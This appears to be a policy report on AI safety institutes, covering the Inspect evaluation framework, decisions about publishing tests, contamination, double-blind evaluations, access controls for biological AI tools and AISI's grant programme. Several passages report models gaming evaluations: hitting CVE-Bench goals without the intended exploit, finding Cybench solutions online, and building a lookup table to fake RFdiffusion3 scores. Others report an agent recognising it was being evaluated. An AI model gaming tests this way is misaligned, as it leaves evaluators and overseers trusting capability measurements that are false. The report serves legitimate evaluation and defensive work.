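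The Run layer is a target for attackers because it holds the institute's research and unpublished tests. UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used models to look for security mistakes in its own cloud systems. Scale is most valuable to an institute that developers won't give early access to their models, because open-weight models may be the best it can study.

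AISI's suggestion that organisations could use the Playbook as a model for "building their own AISI" is optimistic. The Playbook links to open code only where such code exists, so a reader has to build some of the rest from a description. It also can't supply the engineers, the chips or the agreements with developers. It will probably help a new institute most with planning, because it shows early on which pieces the institute will need and lets it adopt them one at a time.

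### Who uses Inspect

The best evidence of Inspect's quality is that Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own evaluation framework with it. Apollo switched after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. It said that Inspect had features it would have needed months to build, in particular secure sandboxes and tools for studying a model's inner workings. Apollo chose Inspect despite the trouble of switching, whereas an organisation with no framework to replace might have chosen it simply because it was free.

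METR has gone further and built its own cloud platform for evaluations on top of Inspect. One of its engineers calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. METR also contributes code, so AISI benefits too. Both accounts come from an announcement on AISI's website, and AISI had every reason to choose the most flattering examples.

The US government's centre provides more independent evidence. Writing under its former name, CAISI, it describes Inspect as the framework it uses to run evaluations. AISI says other government institutions have also adopted Inspect, but doesn't name them in the Playbook announcement. Allaire has listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the makers of Grok among Inspect's users, without saying how much of their testing relies on it.

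By June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main code, which shows that the project is active and open to outsiders. The figure doesn't measure how many people use Inspect, and someone who fixed one typo may count as much as someone who wrote a major feature.

Wide adoption of one tool can make its errors harder to catch. If the UK and US institutes both run a test on Inspect and get the same result, they have partly checked each other's work, but an error in Inspect would mislead them both. When a result might delay a release or lead to export controls, at least part of the test would be worth repeating with different code.

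### Who maintains the code

Inspect began as a government project, but its documentation now lists UK AISI and Meridian Labs, which Allaire has since founded, as joint developers. According to UK AISI's list of the main extensions, the institute maintains the Kubernetes and Proxmox sandboxes, while Meridian maintains Scout and a charting tool. Other organisations, and in one case an individual developer, maintain further packages.

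IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic has also handed Meridian its tool Petri, which assesses how models behave, so that no AI company would control it. Giving government software to a nonprofit has a similar advantage. Foreign institutes and companies may be more willing to contribute to a project that isn't run entirely by the British state, and the project could survive a change in AISI's priorities. But AISI depends on an outside organisation for software it uses nearly every day.

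Inspect's MIT licence limits that risk because it lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code with very few conditions (UK AISI, *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, 2026). If Meridian closed or took the project in an unwelcome direction, AISI or another institute could continue from its own copy. It would still need engineers who understood the code, so the licence is much more useful to an institute that has a few.

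Maintenance of Inspect Evals has been short of money. AISI has paid Arcadia Impact to manage the collection since January 2025, and by that autumn Arcadia had delivered work worth about £110,000. Arcadia then asked for funding to increase its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to three, but its new contract, for £53,000 over three months, paid for only 1.2. Arcadia calculated that dealing with most bug reports and proposed changes on time would take at least 50% more engineering time than it was going to have.

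Grantmakers on the funding platform Manifund filled the gap with $50,000. Two of them, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, argued that a larger funder ought to take over. They had a point, since the contract, at £53,000 a quarter, would cost about £212,000 a year, or 0.3% of AISI's budget for 2025/26, and one AISI researcher described the collection as core to his work. AISI presumably spent some of the savings on staff time to check and repair tests that Arcadia could not get to.

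### Software from other governments

Other governments' testing software mostly serves different users from Inspect's. Singapore's digital agency launched Project Moonshot in 2024 for organisations that build products on language models. Its intended user is closer to a bank checking its customer-service chatbot than to an institute testing whether an agent can take over a network. Moonshot combines benchmarks with red-teaming tools, and its Apache 2.0 licence is about as permissive as Inspect's.

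NIST's Dioptra, also free, comes from research into attacks on machine learning. Testers use it to measure how much a model's performance drops when somebody alters its input or corrupts its training data, and how well defences work. Japan's institute publishes evaluation guides with accompanying software, which should help companies apply the guidance without writing their own tests.

The American centre is part of NIST, the agency that created Dioptra, but it runs its evaluations on Inspect. Dioptra measures a model's resistance to attack, which is a different task from measuring what an agent can do. The centre's use of Inspect suggests that institutes choose software for what it does more than for which country made it.

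### Build, adopt or pay

For most institutes, it makes sense to start with an existing framework, because the parts that run a test, call a model and keep a log are much the same everywhere, and a small institute would gain little by writing its own. A three-month trial like Apollo's is a good way to decide. An institute can rebuild a few of its existing tests in the new framework and compare the scores. It should then use the same version throughout each round of testing, so that an update doesn't change the results halfway through.

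It makes sense for an institute to build its own software when no existing tool does the job, as with AISI's sandboxes, or when the work is secret. It can get a private component without building a whole framework. UK AISI's *Extensions* explains that outside packages can add model providers, sandboxes, storage systems, monitoring and rules for approving an agent's actions without any change to Inspect itself. A government could connect Inspect to a classified network through an unpublished extension and still receive the public updates.

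Before building a tool, an institute should budget for years of maintenance, because models and the other software the tool depends on keep changing. Inspect's frequent releases include many small fixes to keep it working with new models from OpenAI, Google and others. An institute that can't keep engineers on a tool would do better to contribute the missing feature to an existing one.

It makes sense for an institute to pay an outside organisation for work that is public, continuous and fairly routine, such as converting published benchmarks and fixing them when they break. This frees the institute's own specialists for tests that require security clearance or access to unreleased models. Arcadia's experience suggests that contracts of a few months are too short for this work, because the maintainer can't use them to hire staff and spends part of its time looking for the next grant. A contract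 of a year or more could specify how quickly the maintainer must respond, which tests it must keep working, and how much time it should reserve for urgent requests before a model's release.

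## Deciding which tools, tests and results to publish

An institute that builds a test has to decide how much of it to publish. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), UK AISI said it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results, and that it would publish only some of its findings. That spring it still released Inspect, its software for running tests, for free, and two years later it added the Engineering Playbook. The two policies are compatible because the software that runs a test reveals very little about the questions in it.

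### Five parts of a test

An institute can publish or withhold each part of a test separately. The table shows what the British and American institutes usually do.

| Part | AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Gives away Inspect and much of the software around it | Runs its tests on Inspect and helped design Scout |
| Task design | Describes its cyber ranges in outline | Describes its private coding test in a sentence |
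| Questions and answers | Shares ready-made versions of public benchmarks; keeps other tests private | Mixes public benchmarks with private ones |
| Transcripts | Reports what agents did, with some quotations | Prints excerpts that show how models cheated |
| Findings | Publishes a selection | Publishes a selection, mostly on Chinese models in 2026 |

Both institutes have long had private tests. AISI commissioned its first hacking challenges before it adapted any public ones, according to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. In 2025 the US centre, then called CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek's models on 19 benchmarks, and it built the private ones with universities and other federal agencies.

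UK AISI and CAISI published results from their tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested it on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They also tested it on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. They disclosed that the range has about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. They reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

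Anyone with the skills can repeat the public half of this assessment, ExploitBench, but outsiders have to trust the institutes about the private half, the range. Kimi K3 did better than the open model GLM-5.2 and worse than the best American models on both tests. The private result is therefore at least consistent with one that outsiders can check, which makes it easier to trust.

The assessment came out on 23 July 2026. According to Transformer, the US administration had in June stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, so the ban was either partial or short. The centre's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all concern Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. Its two joint reports with AISI on American models date from late 2024. An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to publish more about companies that never gave it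 any, because they have no access to withdraw.

### What an institute gains by publishing

The strongest reason to publish tests is to let others scrutinise them, because tests contain mistakes that their writers often miss. In CVE-Bench, a public benchmark, agents must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. CAISI, the US centre, runs its own version, with some public tasks and some private ones. When it searched its transcripts, it found that several models had produced the required effect without using the vulnerability. GPT-4o, for example, knocked a server offline by flooding it with random data. CVE-Bench's developers had also found loopholes of this kind and released a corrected version. CAISI planned to adopt the changes, so its partly private test would benefit from work on the public one.

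A fully private test has fewer people to catch its mistakes, and the misconfiguration in Zero Energy got past even its outside reviewers.

Evaluators can also use public tests to check their setup. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and got the same score DeepSeek had reported. But CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because its prompts, agent software and token budgets differ. Institutes need to publish these settings too if they want others to be able to compare results.

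Free tools make it easier to start testing. In announcing Inspect Evals, Allaire said that agent benchmarks had been slow and complicated to set up, and that users could now run them with one command. Allaire also said that peer review was lacking because organisations kept their benchmark code to themselves. Nobody seems to have counted how many organisations have started testing because of free software.

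More than 50 people had contributed to Inspect by November 2024, and that number had more than quadrupled by June 2026. Outside contributors did some work that AISI would otherwise have had to pay for, though AISI had to review what they sent.

### Contamination

The main argument against publishing test questions is contamination, which occurs when a model's score is distorted because the model has seen the test or its answers. This can happen during training, when a benchmark's text ends up in the training data, or during the test, when an agent looks up the answer.

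The US centre, CAISI, has documented the second kind. Cybench is a public set of hacking challenges from past competitions, and many competitors have posted their solutions online. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the solution on the internet, and one in which o3 did. It found no successful cases among the other models, though its search may have missed some. Cutting off internet access prevents this kind of cheating but makes the test somewhat less realistic, and a model can still use answers it learned in training.

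Contamination in training is harder to prove. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old, whereas CAISI put it level with one that was eight months old. The US centre's tests included PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. Some of the scores were:

| Benchmark | Questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
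|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | Public | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (coding) | Private | 60% | 44% | 41% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Claude Opus 4.6 by five points on the public coding test and by 16 on the private one, PortBench. Training on the public test, deliberately or not, would produce this pattern, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, shows almost the same one. PortBench may be harder and so separate strong models from weaker ones more clearly, or both models may have benefited from exposure to public tests. DeepSeek may also have chosen to report the benchmarks on which its model did best, which would explain much of the disagreement without contamination.

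To find out whether a model was trained on a public benchmark's questions, a tester would have to write new questions to the same specification and compare the model's scores on the two sets. A much lower score on the new questions would be good evidence of contamination, because both sets would test roughly the same skill at roughly the same difficulty.

As a precaution, the US centre committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the tests that made DeepSeek look worst. But outsiders can't check whether PortBench is a fair test, and Chinese sceptics could object that the American government wrote it.

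NIST has begun another programme that keeps test data away from developers. Bordoloi (2026) reports that organisations can submit their own datasets and NIST will test models on them in a closed environment. The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so for now it won't help test for dangerous capabilities.

### Other reasons for secrecy

Some tests contain information that could help someone do harm. The marking guide for a test on making biological weapons must contain correct answers, and several hundred of them would be a partial manual. Researchers can often remove the dangerous part and publish the rest. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use protein design tools, omits the specific pathogen, the properties the task targets and the scoring method. Readers can still learn what kind of task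 it was and how the models did, but can't repeat the test exactly.

Developers' secrets also limit what an institute can publish. A transcript from an unreleased model can reveal to competitors what the model can do and how it reasons. AISI gives information about a test only to staff who need it, and uses separate code names for the company and the testing exercise. It also tries not to show developers its full testing method, while telling them enough to trust the results and fix the problems, which usually requires more than a score.

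The last reason for secrecy is that models may recognise a test and behave differently. In AISI's sandbox experiment of April 2026, the agent worked out that it was in an evaluation partly from information it had about AISI. Published descriptions of AISI's tests can end up in the training data of later models, which might make those models more likely to recognise such tests. This seems plausible, but no one has clearly measured it. Researchers would need to give a model two similar tests, only one of which was public before the model was trained, and see whether it recognised the public one more often.

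### What publication does to everyone else

When an institute publishes a dangerous-capability test, developers can use it to make their models safer. WMDP-Bio is a public set of expert-written questions on hazardous biology. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that researchers have widely used it as a rough measure of how much a model could help a malicious user. They have also used it as a target for unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model.

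The same questions can't reliably be used both to train a model and to check whether the training worked. Suppose a developer trains a model until it fails the WMDP-Bio questions. The model may have lost the dangerous knowledge, or only the ability to answer those questions and others like them, and its score would be low either way. An institute can avoid this problem by publishing one set of questions for training and withholding a second set, on the same subjects, for testing.

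Publishing agent tasks could have the opposite effect. A hacking challenge with automatic scoring is also well suited to training a model to hack, because the software rewards success without human help. A developer that trained on a government's challenges would get a more capable model and make the government's test results for that model unreliable.

Free software helps small evaluators most, because they can least afford to write their own. It also helps AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which could easily pay for it, so British taxpayers are in effect giving software to some of the richest companies in the industry. In return, AISI can more easily compare its results with those companies' results.

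Institutes that share software also share its flaws, such as the two faulty scorers that Inspect's developers corrected in October 2026. Security flaws could spread in the same way. Inspect's developers do not appear to have published a security advisory, the formal notice of an exploitable flaw, but this is only mildly reassuring because the October updates also closed gaps in Inspect's sandboxes. Some of the outside packages that Inspect's tests depend on have broken, though there are no known attacks through them. An institute that runs dangerous agents should still install updates quickly and avoid relying on Inspect alone to contain them.

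Free government software could also drive out other suppliers, since a company would struggle to sell a general evaluation framework when a good one is free. Apollo Research gave up its own framework, but it had written that framework for itself, so the change saved effort and took no customer away from a supplier. Scale AI, Irregular and SpecterOps, whose business is building tests or attacking systems, have all worked with government institutes. Inspect seems to replace the routine part of testing and leave the expert part to the market, but this is only an impression without figures on what evaluation companies earn or how many have closed.

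### Testing a secret model with secret questions

When an institute tests a closed model through the developer's interface, it usually protects its questions by having the developer promise not to store them. AISI calls this a non-logging guarantee, and the institute has to trust the developer to keep it.

A double-blind evaluation uses hardware to enforce part of that promise. The model and the questions are loaded into a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents stay encrypted even from the machine's owner. Each side submits its code and secret material, both approve what will run, and the enclave runs the test. The institute gets the model's answers without seeing its trained parameters, and the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers.

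Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model on 27 August, citing benchmark contamination as the reason. Singapore's institute tested the model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit harmful content in a Singaporean context. A separate test used private questions from MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks. Both tests ran on PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AISI and Anthropic had tried the method in 2024, but only with the old public model GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset.

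The 2026 trial was still modest. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from the previous year that an institute would not worry about. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that the enclave ran on a single type of Nvidia chip in Google's own cloud, so Singapore's institute had to trust the hardware to keep its confidential data hidden from Google. Question sets suit this method well, but a cyber range, with many computers and an agent working for hours, would be much harder to fit inside an enclave.

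The US centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to develop ways to run tests when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential (CAISI, 2026).

### Managed access

Managed access means sharing a tool or dataset only with approved users. An institute could use it to let university specialists review a biological question set, or to lend a cyber range to an allied government. Biologists have developed the idea in most detail for biological AI tools, which predict or design molecules such as proteins and can help develop both medicines and weapons.

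In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose several levels of access. They argue that controls make misuse less likely and give developers a basis for overseeing how people use the tool. Users of a fully open tool don't have to say who they are or what they want it for.

Restricting access to a tool works only if the people who are refused it can't easily make it themselves. That used to be a safe assumption because rebuilding a scientific tool took a team of specialists. AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether it still is.

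### Can a coding agent rebuild the tool?

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a description of one of three published biological AI tools and asked them to build and train their own version. ProteinMPNN proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given protein shape. RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, generates new protein structures. The third, which the researchers call CMD, designs drug-like molecules. Its developer has described it in a paper but has not released the code. The researchers withhold its real name and publication date because of commercial sensitivity.

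The agents tested were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. Claude Fable 5 refused the task. Each agent received training data and either the abstract of the tool's paper or the whole paper. It then had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. Each agent made three attempts at each tool from each description, for a total of 72 attempts. A separate computer held the test data and scored the finished tool, so the agent couldn't access the answers.

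The score is the rebuilt tool's result on one main measure, as a percentage of the original tool's result. The averages were as follows, with the abstract-only figure first and the full-paper figure second:

| Agent | CMD | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6% / 100.7% | 101.0% / 109.5% | 19.6% / 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8% / 99.5% | 82.1% / 90.5% | 101.1% / 99.6% (invalid) |
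| Kimi K3 | 100.7% / 99.2% | 87.1% / 92.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5% / 99.9% | 67.9% / 76.7% | 2.1% / 18.2% |

The ProteinMPNN result is the most impressive. When the researchers ran the original developers' training code under the same limits, it reached 89%. Claude Opus 5 beat that with only the abstract and the data. Its scores above 100% don't mean it built a better tool, because it was optimising for one measure and the original developers were not.

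Memory may explain some of this, because ProteinMPNN dates from 2022 and its code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training. A language model that read the transcripts found clear or possible signs of recalled details in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with 7 of the 48 others. The code that Claude Opus 5 wrote from the abstract had the largest overlap with the original, at 6.3% on average. This is a small share, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues could not work out how much it contributed to the score.

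CMD should be a better guide to closed tools, because its code was never public. But it was also the easiest task. The main measure was the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid, and the original tool already scores 97.5%, so no agent could have scored more than about 102.6% of the original's result. The test also covered only the basic generator, not the parts of the tool that optimise molecules for a purpose. The result shows that an agent can build the simple core of a closed product, but not that it can copy the whole product.

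No agent clearly succeeded with RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol got scores that looked perfect by building a lookup table of known protein structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. Anyone who read only the scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion, which is a good reason to publish more than scores. Claude Opus 5's best attempt reached 60%, but almost none of its proteins contained a beta sheet, one of the two main structures found in natural proteins. The original training code also scored zero within 12 hours, so the agents may have failed because the time was too short.

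The 72 attempts cost about $21 each on average, including computing, or roughly $1,500 in total. Someone trying to copy a tool could afford many attempts and keep the best.

### What the result means for access controls

Withholding code does little to protect a tool as simple as ProteinMPNN or the core of CMD. Withholding details from the paper may not help much either. Giving the agents the full paper raised their average ProteinMPNN score from 84.5% to 92.2% but made no clear difference for the other two tools. The agents' memory of ProteinMPNN may have hidden part of the effect.

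Refusals by the strongest closed models don't close this gap, because the open-weight Kimi K3 reached 97.7% in its best ProteinMPNN attempt.

The study provides much less evidence about restricting data, because every agent received suitable training data at the start. A person who had to find, clean and assemble that data would have had a harder job, and might have failed if the important part was secret. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore suggest looking further at data controls. In the CMD test, the developer's exact choice of molecules was unavailable, but about a million similar ones worked well enough. This suggests that keeping a dataset secret helps only if there is no good substitute.

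Developers can also leave dangerous data out of a model's training before they release it. In a companion study published the same day, AISI found that this filtering worked in open-weight protein models but might not survive further training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* draws the same conclusion about coding agents, which can do that further training, and recommends that developers of powerful biological models verify who their users are. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found barriers inside the tools ineffective against current AI agents, so such barriers cannot replace user verification.

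Managed access still makes sense for complex tools that agents can't yet rebuild, and for tools that depend on scarce data. For simple tools, it mainly gives the developer a record of legitimate users. Before relying on access controls, a developer should give an agent the tool's public description and see how much of the tool it can rebuild. Each attempt costs only about $20.

The same problem could affect the institutes' own tests. If an agent can rebuild a tool from an abstract, it may be able to rebuild a test from a detailed description, and a developer could then train on the copy. Outlines like those AISI gives for its ranges are probably still safe to publish, but publishing a full specification may soon reveal almost as much as publishing the test itself.

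### Three decisions

The table applies these considerations to a general framework such as Inspect, a set of questions on dangerous biology, and a cyber range.

| | General framework | Biological question set | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a reader use it to do harm? | Hardly | Yes, especially the answers | Somewhat, as a place to practise |
| Would publication spoil the results? | No | Yes | Yes, if developers train on it |
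| What would a replacement cost? | Publication does not make one necessary | New questions and marking guides from specialists | Months of work; Zero Energy took five |
| Publish | The code, its known flaws and every change | The subjects covered, number of questions, marking method and overall scores | An outline, the scores, the token budget and the differences from a real network |
| Share with approved users | Extensions for other governments' secure systems | The questions, with a few outside specialists who check them | The working range, with allied institutes |
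| Keep secret | Passwords and details of the institute's own network | The answers and most transcripts | The full design, and transcripts that show attacks on real software |

For the biological set, an institute can also publish a few harmless questions in the same style, so that outsiders can judge how well it writes and marks them. It should let at least some independent specialists see the real questions, because a wrong answer in a secret marking guide could go unnoticed for years.

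The right decision about whether to publish a cyber range changes over time. If AISI had published The Last Ones when no model could finish it, it would have lost one of its best measurements. By July 2026, four closed models had finished the range, and Kimi K3 had finished it in one of ten attempts. AISI has since moved on to harder ranges, so it would now lose less by releasing this one. Outside researchers could then use it to check several years of results. The range would still be useful to someone training a model to attack networks, so AISI might reasonably offer it to approved researchers first.

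## Running small grants quickly

AISI has just over 100 technical staff to test models and build tools, which leaves few people to study how AI might disrupt a hospital, a court or a phone network. It can pay university researchers to do that, but ordinary research grants are so slow that the models a team proposes to study may be out of date before the money arrives. AISI therefore announced a programme of "fast grants" in May 2024, but it took 316 days to publish the list of winners.

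### Where the idea comes from

A fast grant is a small research award with a short application and a quick decision. The name comes from Fast Grants, a privately funded programme for Covid research that opened in April 2020. Its founders had learned that leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new virus. The founders' account, *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021), describes how the programme worked.

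A scientist could fill in the form in under 30 minutes. The founders aimed to decide within 48 hours and to pay a few days later. They met the 48-hour target in the first round but took up to two weeks in later rounds, often because they needed to look more closely at earlier results. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, typically takes 200 to 600 days.

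In 2020 the founders raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, averaging roughly $190,000 each. They had expected a few hundred applications and got more than 6,000. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each, which comes to between four and eight minutes of reviewing per application. At least three reviewers read every application that won, but enthusiasm from one or two of them was enough for approval.

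One grant went to a Yale team that showed saliva tests for Covid could work as well as nasal swabs. When the founders surveyed the winners, 64% said their project would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said it had sped the work up by a few months. Winners have some reason to overstate a grant's effect to its funder, and the founders suspect that most would have found money eventually. Their best guess is that the programme brought some important work forward by about six months. A better test would compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, but the founders don't report one.

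Quick funding decisions also didn't guarantee quick research. The founders paid for several trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, mostly because university ethics boards and other internal committees were slow to approve them.

### What speed is worth, and what it costs

AI research has no emergency quite like a pandemic, but the models it studies change unusually fast. At the rates AISI has estimated for cyber tasks, the length of task that leading models can complete would increase by a factor of 2.5 to 4.6 during a 316-day wait. A researcher who applied in May 2024 to study what models could do would have had to rethink the study by the time the money came.

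Some AI research stays useful for longer. A study of how hospitals report software failures, for example, would be nearly as useful a year later. A funder could reserve its quickest process for questions about particular models and take longer over the rest.

Short applications also save researchers' time. AISI's programme received over 300 applications. If each took one person a week, which is a guess, applicants spent more than six working years in total, over nine-tenths of it on proposals that weren't funded. The 6,000 Fast Grants applications, at half an hour each, took less than two working years, and the founders had about ten times as much money to give away.

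The main drawback of quick review is that it is less fair to applicants. The founders openly put finding promising projects ahead of treating every applicant perfectly. They accepted only scientists who ran their own research programmes and already worked on Covid, so universities had in effect done some of the vetting. A large share of the grants went to the top twenty institutions, although reviewers gave no formal credit for reputation. That would be a poor result for a funder that wants to find people it doesn't already know.

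Government funders also have more to check. They have to look for conflicts of interest and risky foreign ties, and in AI they should ask whether the research could help someone do harm. A rejected applicant can complain to an MP. Still, public bodies can move faster than they usually do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* points out that the NIH ran its own temporary fast programme, RADx, during the pandemic.

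### AISI's first grant programme

Michelle Donelan, then the minister responsible for AI, announced up to £8.5 million for the programme at an international AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* (2024). The money was for systemic AI safety, which means protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI instead of making the models safer. As the AI Security Institute explains, a model evaluation may show that a model can support cyberattacks, whereas systemic safety researchers study how vulnerable a power grid is to such attacks and how to make it less so.

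The AI Safety Institute's original notice, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), promised around 20 exploratory grants, with larger bids to follow. It named two partners, the Alan Turing Institute and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. When applications opened on 15 October, the title no longer included the word "fast" and the Turing Institute was no longer listed as a partner. Two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, ran the reviews. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase was worth £4 million, enough for 20 grants at the maximum of £200,000.

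The AI Safety Institute wanted to gather ideas about which problems AI would cause over the next two to five years and to build up a community of researchers. Its suggested topics included how insurers might price the risk of rare catastrophes and what could go wrong when AI agents deal with one another. In *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, its guidance for applicants, the institute said it hoped to fund groups that it had overlooked or underestimated.

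The eligibility rules partly worked against that hope. The lead applicant had to be employed by an eligible British organisation, such as a university, business or charity. Foreign researchers could join as partners and receive up to 30% of the money, but independent researchers couldn't apply without finding an employer to host them. Each person could lead only one application.

At first, applicants only had to give an approximate budget, which spared most of them much work. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the 300-odd applications to 82. AISI had reserved the right to make part of this cut by lottery, but it is unclear whether it did. A lottery is a reasonable way to choose among middling proposals that reviewers can't reliably rank, and it saves them from spending days on tiny differences.

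The 82 applicants then had to supply a detailed budget, information about their partners and the information EPSRC needed for its background checks. A panel led by Siân John, the chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, scored them on merit and likely impact. AISI made the final selection of 20, about one in 15 of all applications, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

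This arrangement let AISI draw on EPSRC's experience and pool of reviewers while still picking projects it could use. It also meant that a grant of at most £200,000 went through four rounds of judgement or checking, whereas Fast Grants gave out similar sums after one round.

### Where the 316 days went

The published dates divide the wait into three parts.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of total |
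|---|---|---|---|
| From announcement to opening | 22 May to 15 October 2024 | 146 | 46% |
| Applications open | 15 October to 26 November 2024 | 42 | 13% |
| From deadline to published awards | 26 November 2024 to 3 April 2025 | 128 | 41% |
| Total | | 316 | 100% |

Nearly half the time passed before anyone could apply. A general election explains some of the delay. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called it on the day of the announcement, and British officials avoid new commitments during a campaign. But the campaign lasted only six weeks, and the new Labour government kept the programme. AISI presumably spent much of the summer agreeing the process with EPSRC and Innovate UK and writing the rules. It could have done that before the announcement, though a minister who wants to announce something at a summit may not wait.

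The AI Safety Institute (AISI) planned to start projects fairly quickly, 71 days after the deadline, with Christmas in between. According to its *Systemic Safety Grants*, reviewers would finish the first cut by mid-December, the panel would meet in early January, AISI would decide by the middle of the month, and projects would begin on 5 February.

AISI announced the winners 57 days after the planned start and hasn't said why. The last background checks and the negotiation of 20 grant agreements are likely causes. The institute also changed its name and emphasis on 14 February, which may have led it to review the list again. Some winners may have heard before the public did, but the announcement described what the projects would do "over the next 12 months", so most had probably only just begun.

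A late start is awkward for university teams because they have to hire people for fixed periods. A researcher who expected a job in February may have taken another by April, so a reliable start date can matter more to applicants than an early one.

The terms were also strict for such small grants. AISI would allow no extensions except in cases covered by equality law. Grantees had to report every quarter on money and progress, attend regular meetings and workshops, and tell their project officer immediately if spending differed from the annual plan by more than 5%. By contrast, Fast Grants asked for a one-paragraph update each month and let scientists move money to any other Covid research. AISI's rules make it harder to waste public money, but they also make it harder to drop a plan when a new model makes it pointless, which is likely to happen during a year of AI research.

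### Three of the projects

The 20 projects covered subjects as varied as AI in judges' decisions, safety training for union members, and agents that manage telecom networks.

One team, from the University of Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology, tested whether 25 AI models could tell where photographs were taken, using several collections of images. In one collection, which resembled pictures on social media, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 61% of the photos within a kilometre of the right spot, while the best open-weight model placed 36%. GPT-4.1 did much worse on more varied images from around the world.

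These results are directly useful because a stalker could try the same thing with only a holiday photo and a public chatbot. The team's report with the campaign group Privacy International, described in the group's *Nowhere to Hide?*, covers risks from covert surveillance to discriminatory policing and the gaps in the relevant law. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month that AISI announced the grants, so the team was testing a current model. OpenAI has since replaced it several times, so the accuracy figures are probably too low for today's models.

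The second project, at the Alan Turing Institute, studied how to keep AI-generated disinformation from causing public disorder after terrorist attacks and similar events. In February 2026 the Turing's security research centre published a report on this. The report is very likely a result of the grant, since the centre employs Sam Stockwell, one of the project's three leaders. The researchers found that such disinformation had accompanied at least 15 major crises (Poland Insight, *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*). They recommended that the government set out in advance how it would respond, because its existing crisis plans can't cope with the speed and scale of the problem (summarised in Horton (2026), *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). That advice reached ministers about 21 months after the programme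 was announced, and choosing the winners had taken more than ten of those months.

Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham received the third grant, to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. The choice now looks far-sighted, because in summer 2026 AISI, OpenAI and Irregular all had to explain how their own tests had reached real people or companies. It is less clear what the project produced, or whether AISI used any of it when it investigated itself.

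AISI doesn't appear to have published an overall account of what the 20 projects found. Two substantial reports would be a respectable result from 20 exploratory grants, since many such projects lead nowhere, but outsiders can't judge the programme properly without knowing what the others found.

### The second phase

AISI had told applicants that its main measures of success for the first phase would include finding promising directions for bigger grants in a second phase, and £4.5 million of the £8.5 million was left for later rounds. No further phase appears to have followed. By mid-2025 AISI's grants page listed the programme as closed, described its objectives in the past tense and did not mention another phase.

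AISI started the £5 million Challenge Fund four weeks before it announced the winners of the systemic grants. The sum is close to what was left over, so the new fund may have replaced the second phase, although no public document links the two. AISI's larger awards now come from the Alignment Project, an international research fund with a different subject.

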